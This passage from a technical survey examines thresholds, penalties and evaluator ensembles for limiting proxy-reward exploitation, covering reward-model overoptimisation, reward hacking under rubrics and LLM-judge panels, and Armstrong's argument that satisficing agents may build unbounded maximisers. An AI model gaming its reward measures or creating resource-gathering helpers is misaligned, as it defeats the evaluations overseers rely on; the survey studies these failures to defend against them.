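Even where the constrained and penalised forms have the same solution, the designer chooses a different number in each. In the constrained form, the designer sets a required average, such as 0.75, in the units of the score. In the penalised form, the designer sets a weight, such as 0.6, which is an exchange rate between score and divergence, and few people could predict its effect. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable weight by trial and error took seven full training runs.

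The usual alternative lets λ change during training. It starts at zero, rises while the average score is below the target and falls while the average is above it, but never goes below zero. Each adjustment is a small step size times the current shortfall. Ramirez and colleagues compared this with fixed weights on a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, landed on 70%. The 14 smallest reached at most 54%, and the six largest reached 75% or more. The adjustable weight landed on 70% with 15 of 20 step sizes over the same range. Its accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target, though Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. The adjustments made each run about 5% slower.

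These advantages are smaller for a proxy of creative quality, because a reward model's score of 0.75 for a story has no meaning outside the experiment, unlike a predicted probability of 70%. Ramirez and colleagues list proxies with no clear threshold among the cases where a penalty may fit better. They also mention that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that the requirement is impossible to meet. If the requirement is a proxy score, that growth is also dangerous, because once the multiplier λ is large enough, the score outweighs everything else and the constrained method ends up maximising it.

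### The displacement argument

A pass mark determines which outputs are acceptable, but not which acceptable output the system should produce. The system then maximises whatever is used to choose among them, and if that is another flawed measure, the system can exploit it too. The displacement argument against pass marks is that they move exploitation from the quality measure to the next measure the system maximises.

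The usual next measure to optimise is diversity, usually expressed as entropy. With only the three responses to choose from, maximising entropy subject to an average score of 0.75 gives the same 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12 as before. If the single response that scores 0 is replaced with a million strings of gibberish, each also scoring 0, the most diverse distribution with an average of 0.75 produces the top response 75% of the time and gibberish 25% of the time. The response scoring 0.5 almost disappears. Entropy is highest when nearly all of the permitted shortfall in quality comes from gibberish, because there are so many more gibberish strings to choose from. Pan and colleagues saw a milder form of this in training, where entropy rose on wrong answers and the reward fell sharply until they counted entropy only on correct ones.

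A gate at 0.5 removes the gibberish but not outputs that pass by a trick. Suppose a generator can make 100 genuine puzzles that pass, plus one worthless puzzle that also passes and has a decorative corner with 10,000 possible patterns. The most diverse distribution over passing outputs gives all 10,100 the same probability, so 99% of its output is the worthless puzzle. If that puzzle made up only 1% of the original model's passing output, a system that stayed as close as possible to the original would keep it at 1%. How well the gate works therefore depends on what the system optimises among the outputs that pass.

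Displacement also affects the quality measure. When variety and quality conflict, the best permitted solution lies on the limit, as in the cosine example, so nearly everything the system produces scores just enough to pass. Outputs that the quality measure overrates become especially useful to the search because they widen the range of variety available. Maximising diversity therefore ends up exploiting the quality measure's errors again.

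Moving the target can still help, because the new measure may be harder to exploit than the old one, or its exploits may fail the quality test. A designer can also put a threshold on diversity, but still has to choose among the outputs that meet both thresholds. Optimisation stops moving to new measures when the final choice doesn't reward extremes, as with a random draw or a rule that keeps the original model's proportions. Such a rule inherits the original model's faults and habits, so a designer who wants more variety than that model offers has to accept some risk of displacement. Researchers have sought more variety by requiring game-playing agents to differ from one another while keeping a minimum return. Chess puzzle generators have exploited the diversity filters meant to keep their output varied.

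### Satisficers that choose to maximise

A more radical objection is that an agent that plans may meet its threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser, or by building one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that accepts any course of action whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If the threshold is nine paperclips, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. A maximiser of the same utility would obtain at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, so creating one passes the test whenever satisficing does. It may also be the simplest action available, since the maximiser would then work out the difficult details. Armstrong concludes that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a way to forbid this.

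A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its threshold. In a game show with a coin toss, the loser gets eight paperclips. The winner is offered nine and, on refusing them, gets ten. A satisficer with a threshold of nine knows that it would accept the nine, so its expected winnings before the toss are only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the nine, so its expected winnings are nine. Another reader replied that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy in advance could simply plan to refuse the nine, without rewriting itself. That agent acts like a maximiser here, but when several strategies meet the threshold, it can still use its original rule to choose among them.

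That rule is the weak point of both Armstrong's argument and the agent he describes. The argument shows only that the agent is permitted to maximise, not that it will. An agent whose current course already meets the threshold has no reason to change. But the threshold alone doesn't determine which action the agent takes when many would pass, so it can't ensure that the agent won't maximise. One suggested rule is to reach the threshold as quickly as possible, but the agent would then maximise speed instead, which is another case of displacement.

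Other readers objected that Armstrong had put the threshold in the wrong place. His agent caps the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, much as an average constraint lets one extreme maze make up for many trivial ones. If the cap applies to the number actually made, that gamble is worthless. Armstrong replied that such an agent is an ordinary maximiser with a bounded utility. It gains nothing from a tenth paperclip, but it can keep counting its nine to become more certain that it has them. In another discussion, *Defining a proper satisficer*, a commenter objected that an agent content with a modest result would still use everything it has against an opponent that made its threshold hard to reach. The proposer replied that a satisficer's designers want to avoid this kind of behaviour.

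Penalising overshoot works better. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers*, from 2017, describes agents that maximise some function of expected utility and generally have no reason to turn themselves into maximisers of the utility itself. If the function peaks at nine paperclips, a successor that pursued a hundred would be a failure. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, he finds that an agent whose expected utility must stay between two bounds is stable in the same limited sense, but odd. Such an agent may avoid information if its acceptable values have a gap in the middle. Suppose it accepts values from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10, and a piece of news would lead it to a plan worth 1 or a plan worth 9 with equal probability. Both plans are acceptable, but the expected value before the news arrives is 5, which is not. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* presents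 algorithms that make an expected quantity equal to a target instead of as large as possible.

An upper bound on an agent's own behaviour does not limit the helpers it might build. One of Armstrong's readers thought this was the real problem, because a simple way to reach a modest goal is often to create something that gathers resources without limit, and that helper may carry on after the agent has reached its goal. A program that draws puzzles at random and discards those that fail cannot build such a helper, because it does not choose among plans.

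## Experiments in which true quality can be measured

Theory doesn't establish how a real proxy's errors relate to quality, but experiments can measure this with a gold evaluator, whose scores are treated as true quality. Most researchers use a large reward model for this instead of human ratings, the natural standard, because tracking quality through a whole training run takes a great many ratings.

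### The gold-evaluator design

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design that most later work copies. The researchers used language models that answered written instructions. They treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of the answers, and proceeded in four steps.

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers marked whichever response had the higher gold score as preferred. They collected 100,000 such comparisons.
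2. They trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, on 90,000 of the comparisons and used the rest to check it.
3. They optimised a language model against the proxy alone, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of *n* responses (best-of-*n*).
4. They scored the results with both reward models.

The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model was much larger because real human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

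As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-*n* the divergence needs no measurement, because it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With the original model's gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

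reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial return on moving away from the original model, and β is the rate at which that return shrinks. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to *n* = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the original model, because its slope there is infinite.

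Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, the score peaks at *n* = 147, loses a third of its gain by *n* = 60,000, and loses all of it by about 24 million. The score falls slowly as *n* grows because each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many candidates.

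Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the training examples, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher long after the extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not have made the gold score fall.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make the gold score peak earlier. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score achievable at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

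A designer who wants to stop near the peak could limit either the divergence or the proxy score. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar effect, so a divergence limit that suits one method would be wrong for the other. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, which is a reason to limit the score instead, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

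Experimenters can study hand-written proxies, the usual kind in game generation, in the same way. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds a proxy from features such as a response's length, repetition and relevance, and checks whether the gold score keeps rising with it during training. A proxy that passes this check needs no upper limit within the range tested.

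### Training up to the proxy point

Gao and colleagues traced the curve but did not test a rule for where to stop on it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested such a rule in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They first looked for the *proxy point*, the proxy score beyond which true quality falls, and then trained a model to reach that score without exceeding it.

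GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Two proxies compared its line with the one in the original transcript. METEOR measures the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise. The researchers defined true quality as the average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the original line and three of variety or length.

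To find the proxy points, the researchers trained models to maximise one proxy at a time with no KL penalty, and recorded both proxies and the quality measure during training. In each case quality rose and then fell. Because the two proxies are correlated, training on one also changes the other, so they fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores and took its highest point. This point differed from the pair of separate peaks, and training towards it gave better results. A threshold that is right for a proxy used alone can therefore be wrong when a second proxy is added. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

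In the most successful version, the model had to stay as close as possible to the original while its average scores equalled the two thresholds. In each round it wrote lines for a batch of conversations, and the program worked out how far each line did better or worse than expected on METEOR, on intent and on closeness to the original model. It then trained the model on the combination

(2 − *w*₁ − *w*₂) × closeness + *w*₁ × METEOR + *w*₂ × intent.

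The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are Lagrange multipliers that change during training, but here they stay between −1 and 1. When a proxy's average stays above its threshold, its weight can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared this with several other rules. All of them build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

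| Method | What training aims for | Requirement on average proxy scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | High weighted sum of proxies, near the original model | None | Lower quality than the best two |
| PPO-SAT | Small squared distance from the thresholds | None beyond the aim itself | Lower quality than the best two |
| All-PPO | High weighted sum of proxies | At most the threshold | Unstable, lower quality than the best two |
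| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | At least the threshold | Second best at the end |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Equal to the threshold | Best at the end, by a small margin |

The comparison was fair in the number of training runs used for tuning. Finding the proxy points took ten, and the researchers also allowed PPO and PPO-SAT ten each to find good fixed weights. When they trained for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO held up better than PPO.

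μ-PPO is the closest of these rules to a pass mark, because it sets a minimum and gives no credit for exceeding it. But nothing held its intent score at the threshold, and the score kept rising. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this may explain why μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO, which penalises overshooting. All the requirements also apply to averages, so an intent threshold of 0.48 lets about half the lines miss the original's category. The experiment therefore supports aiming for a moderate average, but it did not test pass marks for individual outputs.

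The thresholds had to be quite accurate. Setting both 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. Setting both 10% too high also reduced quality, because training gave too little weight to closeness to the original and pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful. This is the usual danger when the model can't meet a requirement, because both weights climb to 1 and closeness is left with a weight of 0.

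The measure of true quality is the weakest part of the study. Moskovitz and colleagues picked its six components so that exploitation would occur, and they say they were not trying to model human preferences. They also used the measure both to choose the thresholds and to judge the results, though the model had no access to it during training. A separate measure, or human readers, might have ranked the methods differently.

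### A second test with larger models

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with ξ-PPO and other methods in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their language model had 7 billion parameters, the gold evaluator 8 billion, and the three proxies 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion. To set the threshold, they trained models on the proxy several times without restraint, found the point in each run where the gold score began to fall, and used the most conservative one.

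The constraint kept the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation begins. Response length also varied unpredictably during training, more than under any other method.

In theory the gold score should have settled, because only one distribution is closest to the original model at a given average proxy score. But training may not reach that distribution. Moskovitz and colleagues had already pointed out that, with their procedure, only the average of the models produced during training is guaranteed to converge, not the final model. Until training converges, many different models can have the same proxy score, and some are much better than others.

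Dai and colleagues were testing a rival method as a baseline, which is a reason for some suspicion, and they altered it by replacing the smooth limit on the weights with a simple cut-off because their runs had fewer training steps. But they used the version that Moskovitz and colleagues had found best, and they used it with a single proxy, which should have made the threshold easier to find.

Their own method, BSPO, also contains a gate, but it tests how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to appear in the reward model's training data, rather than the quality of the response. The reward model learns to predict this probability as well as to score responses. When the language model is trained, any token with a predicted probability below 1 in 10,000 receives a very low value, and otherwise the language model maximises the proxy as usual. This keeps the language model to the kinds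 of response that the proxy can evaluate. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold evaluator on 76% of comparisons when the response contained no such token, and on only 58% when it did. BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three proxies, and it does not require knowing the score at which quality peaks.

Dai and colleagues also ran a check without a gold reward model, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate human judges. Responses from ordinary PPO won 51% of comparisons with the original model's responses after 79 training steps, but only 47% after 158. BSPO's share rose from 58% to 62%. Over-optimisation therefore also occurs when the judge isn't a gold reward model, although GPT-4o is still only a substitute for human judges. They didn't include ξ-PPO in this check, so the results don't show how well thresholds work.

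### What a threshold costs

In both tests the researchers found the threshold by letting exploitation happen and using the gold scores to see where it began. The main weakness of the approach is that finding a good threshold requires trusted judgements, and designers use a proxy because those are scarce. Anyone who can track true quality during training could also stop when it peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues call that option simple but expensive, and add that it works poorly for a combination of proxies, because the components stop being useful at different times.

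A threshold reduces the number of trusted judgements needed only if the designer can reuse it, and neither test gives much reason to expect that reuse will work. In the conversation task, adding a second proxy changed the best thresholds. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, a threshold taken from unconstrained runs did not keep the gold score steady in a constrained run.

Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find thresholds more efficiently by searching within a single run. Their program starts with three pairs of thresholds near the original model's scores, trains towards each pair in turn and measures true quality there. It then replaces the worst pair with a new one on the far side of the other two, and repeats. This is the Nelder–Mead method, a standard way to search without gradients. The search gave strong results in 256,000 training steps, whereas the ten exploratory runs and a final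 run together take about 1.4 million. It sometimes stopped at a local peak, and the researchers concede that the range of reachable thresholds was small enough for the starting pairs to include a decent one by luck. The search mainly saves computing time. Every pair still needs a trusted evaluation, which the researchers describe as a weakness of all the methods they compared.

A cautious designer can set the pass mark low. In the conversation task, this sacrificed some quality but kept the model closer to the original, where the proxy is more reliable. The method still did poorly for Dai and colleagues, even though they had chosen their most conservative point.

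Developers can also use trusted judgements to renew the proxy instead of locating its limit. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers split a run into *k* equal stages and trained a new reward model before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each stage add up, the final gold score rises by β*d* ln *k*. Under their formula, the peak is then *k* times as far from the original model and *k* times as high. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail when *k* is large.

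### Tuning selection from an unchanging generator

Measuring true quality takes much less effort when the generator does not change. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies sampling several responses from a model and selecting one by its proxy score. True reward again rises and then collapses as the number of candidates, *n*, grows. The paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold. It is a limit on how hard to select, such as a value of *n*, not a score that a response must reach. The HedgeTune algorithm finds this limit from a set of samples with known true rewards. The designer needs to collect these samples only once, but the paper still lists this requirement as a main limitation.

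One set is enough because selection only reweights candidates that the generator already produces. Let *m*(*u*) be the average true quality of candidates that outscore a fraction *u* of the generator's output. The winner of a best-of-*n* draw has an expected quality of

∫ *m*(*u*) × *n* *u*^(*n* − 1) d*u*, taken from 0 to 1,

so an estimate of *m* gives the result for every *n* without further judgements. It also gives the best pass mark for a filter that draws at random from whatever passes. Raising the mark helps as long as the candidates right at the mark are worse than the average of those above it, and the best mark is where the two are equal.

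In the running example with 1% exploits, this rule gives a mark that about 12% of candidates pass, and the expected quality is 0.86. Best-of-*n* does best at *n* = 9, where the expected quality is only 0.70. Both rules examine eight or nine candidates on average and pick an exploit 8% to 9% of the time, but the gate selects better genuine candidates. This result agrees with Taylor's theorem and depends on the assumption that exploits outscore everything else.

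The calibration set can be small if the designer chooses it well. Suppose people can judge 100 candidates. If the designer picks these at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them is an exploit, and the designer will then set the mark far too high. If the designer instead generates 1,000 candidates and has people judge the 100 with the highest proxy scores, about ten of those will be exploits. The designer learns nothing about lower-scoring candidates this way, but a filter would reject those anyway.

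Softer selection is a common alternative to a lower *n*. Soft best-of-*n* draws one of the *n* candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores, and a parameter β sets how strongly the scores count. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The experiment compared four values of β with ordinary best-of-*n* on 60 cases, ten times each, with 75 candidates per choice. It measured how often the robot completed its task safely and how often it broke a safety constraint. No single value was best on both measures for every type of error in the scores, and the paper calls the improvement modest. A designer who doesn't know what kind of error a proxy has would still need some trusted judgements to choose β.

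### Rechecking a test after training

Once training changes the generator, the old calibration set no longer describes its output. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that adjusting the tests to match human judgments of new outputs can go wrong because the generator has improved.

Suppose a puzzle is good only if it is both solvable and interesting, and a program tests solvability. A designer might rate the program by how often it scores a random good puzzle above a random bad one, counting ties as half. If *q* is the share of bad puzzles that are solvable but dull, a perfect solvability test gets a rating of 1 − *q*/2. Early in training, most bad puzzles may be unsolvable, so the rating is near 1. Once training has made nearly every puzzle solvable, *q* approaches 1 and the rating approaches 0.5, the same as guessing, even though the test still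 detects solvability perfectly.

In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiment on school mathematics problems, an answer had to meet a format rule and a second requirement. Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%, but a learned format checker's rating fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The checker still ranked successful answers above wrongly formatted ones 99.5% of the time.

A designer who trusted the rating might retrain the checker on the new outputs. These contain hardly any format errors, so the checker can lose its ability to recognise such errors, even if people label every example correctly. In an experiment on electrocardiogram data, this retraining made the checker worse on outputs from other generators and led to more broken constraints later. Keeping examples of the old failures in the data prevented the damage. The designer of a puzzle generator can do the same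 by saving unsolvable levels from before training and testing the solver on them.

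## Experiments with several evaluators instead of one

A designer who doesn't want to rely on one evaluator can have several judge the same candidate. An exploit then has to fool all of them, which should be harder than fooling one if their errors differ. How much harder depends on how often the evaluators are wrong about the same candidates.

### Ways to combine evaluators

An evaluator ensemble can average its members' scores or take the lowest one. It can also subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average, usually a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. A gate accepts only the candidates that every member passes. The table applies these rules to three invented candidates.

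| Candidate | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance | Gate at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 | Pass |
| Fools two evaluators | 10, 10, 3 | 7.7 | 3 | 2.2 | Fail |
| Fools all three | 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 10 | 10.0 | Pass |

When the scores are averaged, two evaluators that wrongly score a candidate highly outweigh the third. The other rules prevent this, but none of them rejects a candidate that all three evaluators wrongly score highly. The gate treats that candidate as equal to the sound one, while the three scoring rules all rank it first. If every evaluator has the same pass mark, a candidate passes the gate exactly when its lowest score reaches that mark. However, most ensemble experiments maximise the lowest score, so they test the combination of evaluators and not the pass mark.

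Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two responses to a prompt is better, and adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt doesn't affect those comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the minimum is meaningless if each model has its own constants. They trained their models to keep the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero. A fixed pass mark has the same weakness even with a single reward model, because it could be lenient for one prompt and strict for another.

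### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose each of three evaluators passes 10% of bad candidates and 90% of good ones. If their errors are independent, requiring all three to pass a candidate lets through 0.1% of bad candidates (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) but rejects about 27% of good ones. Requiring at least two passes would let through 2.8% of bad candidates and reject 2.8% of good ones.

Suppose the evaluators share a blind spot that covers 5% of bad candidates. Each still passes 10% of bad candidates overall, made up of everything in the blind spot and about one in nineteen of the rest. But 5.01% of bad candidates now pass all three evaluators, fifty times the rate if the evaluators were independent. Adding more evaluators with the same blind spot can't bring the rate below 5%, and each one rejects another tenth of the remaining good work. Ten evaluators would together reject 65% of good work.

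Training can turn the extra strictness into a disadvantage. Suppose half of a generator's candidates are good, and each round of training changes how often it makes each kind of candidate in proportion to that kind's pass rate, as in the earlier model. Good candidates fail each test by chance 10% of the time, while the bad candidates that pass always do. After ten rounds, bad candidates make up 22% of the output with one evaluator and 54% with all three. Using three evaluators gives better results for the first three rounds but worse results from the fourth, because rejecting more good candidates gives the bad ones that always pass a larger advantage.

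### Reward-model ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested the three scoring rules with the gold-evaluator design. The researchers trained five reward models from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. The main reward models had 44 million parameters, and the gold evaluator had 7 billion.

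With best-of-*n* on up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules gave final gold scores up to about 30% higher than a typical single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. (The abstract gives the largest gain as 70%.) With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when using the average rule, but not when using the minimum or the disagreement penalty. The gains over a single model look smaller prompt by prompt. The gold evaluator scored the minimum rule's answer higher than the single model's in 58.3% of comparisons, and the average rule's answer higher in 57.8%.

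Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Using the minimum score or the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times when training maximised their average, but only about 20% under the disagreement penalty. Maximising the average had evidently moved the language model towards responses that some of the five scored too highly.

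Picking the best of the five in advance would have been hard. In one comparison, best-of-*n* did not exploit the reward model with the highest error on held-out data, but it did exploit models with lower error.

The conclusion that ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation did not hold up well on human data. The flipped labels were random, but human raters may share a preference, such as for longer answers, that every reward model can learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and also varied the reward models more. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then trained each five times on the preference data, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

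Ensembles of five reward models did better when the models had different pretraining than when they shared it. In summarising Reddit posts, the best-of-*n* summaries beat the original model's 90% of the time with different pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model, as judged by a larger reward model. Using the minimum of the ensemble's scores generally worked less well than using the average, although it did slightly better on the Reddit task with smaller reward models.

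Some exploits worked against every kind of ensemble. When the researchers trained a chat assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, while models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between the members is a good sign of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. When they do, a penalty for disagreement is close to zero in the cases where it is most needed.

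Later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists methods that give one network several scoring layers, train small add-on modules or average the parameters of several models. But in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensemble members that shared a pretrained network were less diverse than members that did not, so these methods may reduce the independence that makes an ensemble useful.

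### Panels of language-model judges

Many developers now use general-purpose language models as judges, often from several companies in the hope that their errors will differ. A common measure of how far they differ is the *effective number of votes*,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten votes. If ρ is 1, they count as one.

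Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

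The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. This comparison favours the single judge, because a designer needs trusted answers to know which judge is best. Kohli also cautions that the correlations may differ when judges assess open-ended work, and that the majority view is not always correct when people disagree.

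More capable judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% at a correlation of 0.56. Using judges from different companies made little difference, since the correlation was 0.42 among frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among the three Gemini models.

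Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel's errors more independent. The errors of frontier judges and smaller open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three frontier judges alone were more accurate, at 93.3%, because the weaker judges were wrong more often. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges had a smaller advantage and the mixed panel was the most accurate.

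The effective number of votes therefore measures redundancy, not accuracy. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels the attributes of products in online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single combination. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference between families, so a designer can't assume that either result will carry over to judging stories or puzzles.

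These studies also tested judges on fixed sets of questions, so a panel's error rate could be much higher on the output of a generator trained on that panel's verdicts.

### Rubrics and gates

A rubric lists criteria for quality, and a judge checks a response against each one. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on such rewards and then had three frontier models from different companies recheck the responses. They measured the share of newly credited criteria that the training judge accepted but all three other models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

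Even the stronger judge did not guarantee better answers. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. All three agreed on the direction, so another judge with the same rubric would probably have missed the problem that the question about overall quality revealed. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise, and about 90% of the rubric's weight was for including things.

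*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of this problem to adding up the scores for individual criteria. In its method, a language model sorts a medical checklist into two to five groups, and a response earns credit for a group only if it meets all the criteria in it. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which a model meets independently 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. If the scores are added up, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the expected reward. If the response must meet all three criteria, the same improvement adds 0.018 for an easy criterion and 0.081 for the hard one, because the hard one is usually what makes the group fail. Training therefore rewards improvement most on the criterion the model fails most often.

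In the experiment, a language model graded how appropriate the answers were, using criteria written by physicians that were not used in training.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
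| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria undid about a third of the damage, but partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well as the strict groups. The benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, and the experiment gives no evidence that a pass/fail rule is better than a graded one. All the trained models remained less appropriate than the untrained one. With several groups, the reward is still the sum of their scores, so a model can still raise it by adding extra material.

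Putting everything behind one gate makes learning harder. The training method compares several responses to the same prompt, and with this setup about two thirds of these sets received identical rewards, which gave the model nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training an agent, reports a similar trade-off. The agent had been exploiting extra rewards for good behaviour, and stopped once it could earn them only with a correct answer. The measure of correctness gave partial credit, so many attempts passed the gate. On a task where almost every attempt fails, such a gate would remove nearly all guidance, according to the account.

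Some designs combine a pass mark with a weighted sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of the scores on all the criteria. Extra detail can't compensate for missing an essential criterion, but a response that passes still gains from a higher score, so the incentive to exploit the sum remains.

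How strict a rubric gate is also depends on its judge. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the judge accepted a response that left out one of several things the criterion required.

### Automated players of different ability

Game designers can also combine evaluators by requiring them to disagree. A level passes if a capable automated player completes it and a limited one fails, which suggests the level requires the skill the limited player lacks. Chess puzzle generators have compared deep and shallow searches for a similar purpose.

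Khalifa, Green and colleagues (2019) used this test in *Intentional Computational Level Design* to generate short *Super Mario Bros.* scenes that call for a particular skill. The capable player was a search program that had won the first Mario AI competition. The limited players were copies of it with one restriction each: one could not run, one could not hold the jump button for long, and one could not see enemies. A scene scored 1 if the capable player won and the limited player lost. Otherwise its score was the difference between the distances they travelled, divided by the scene's length, so failing scenes scored higher the closer they came to passing. Among scenes that passed, the search favoured simple ones.

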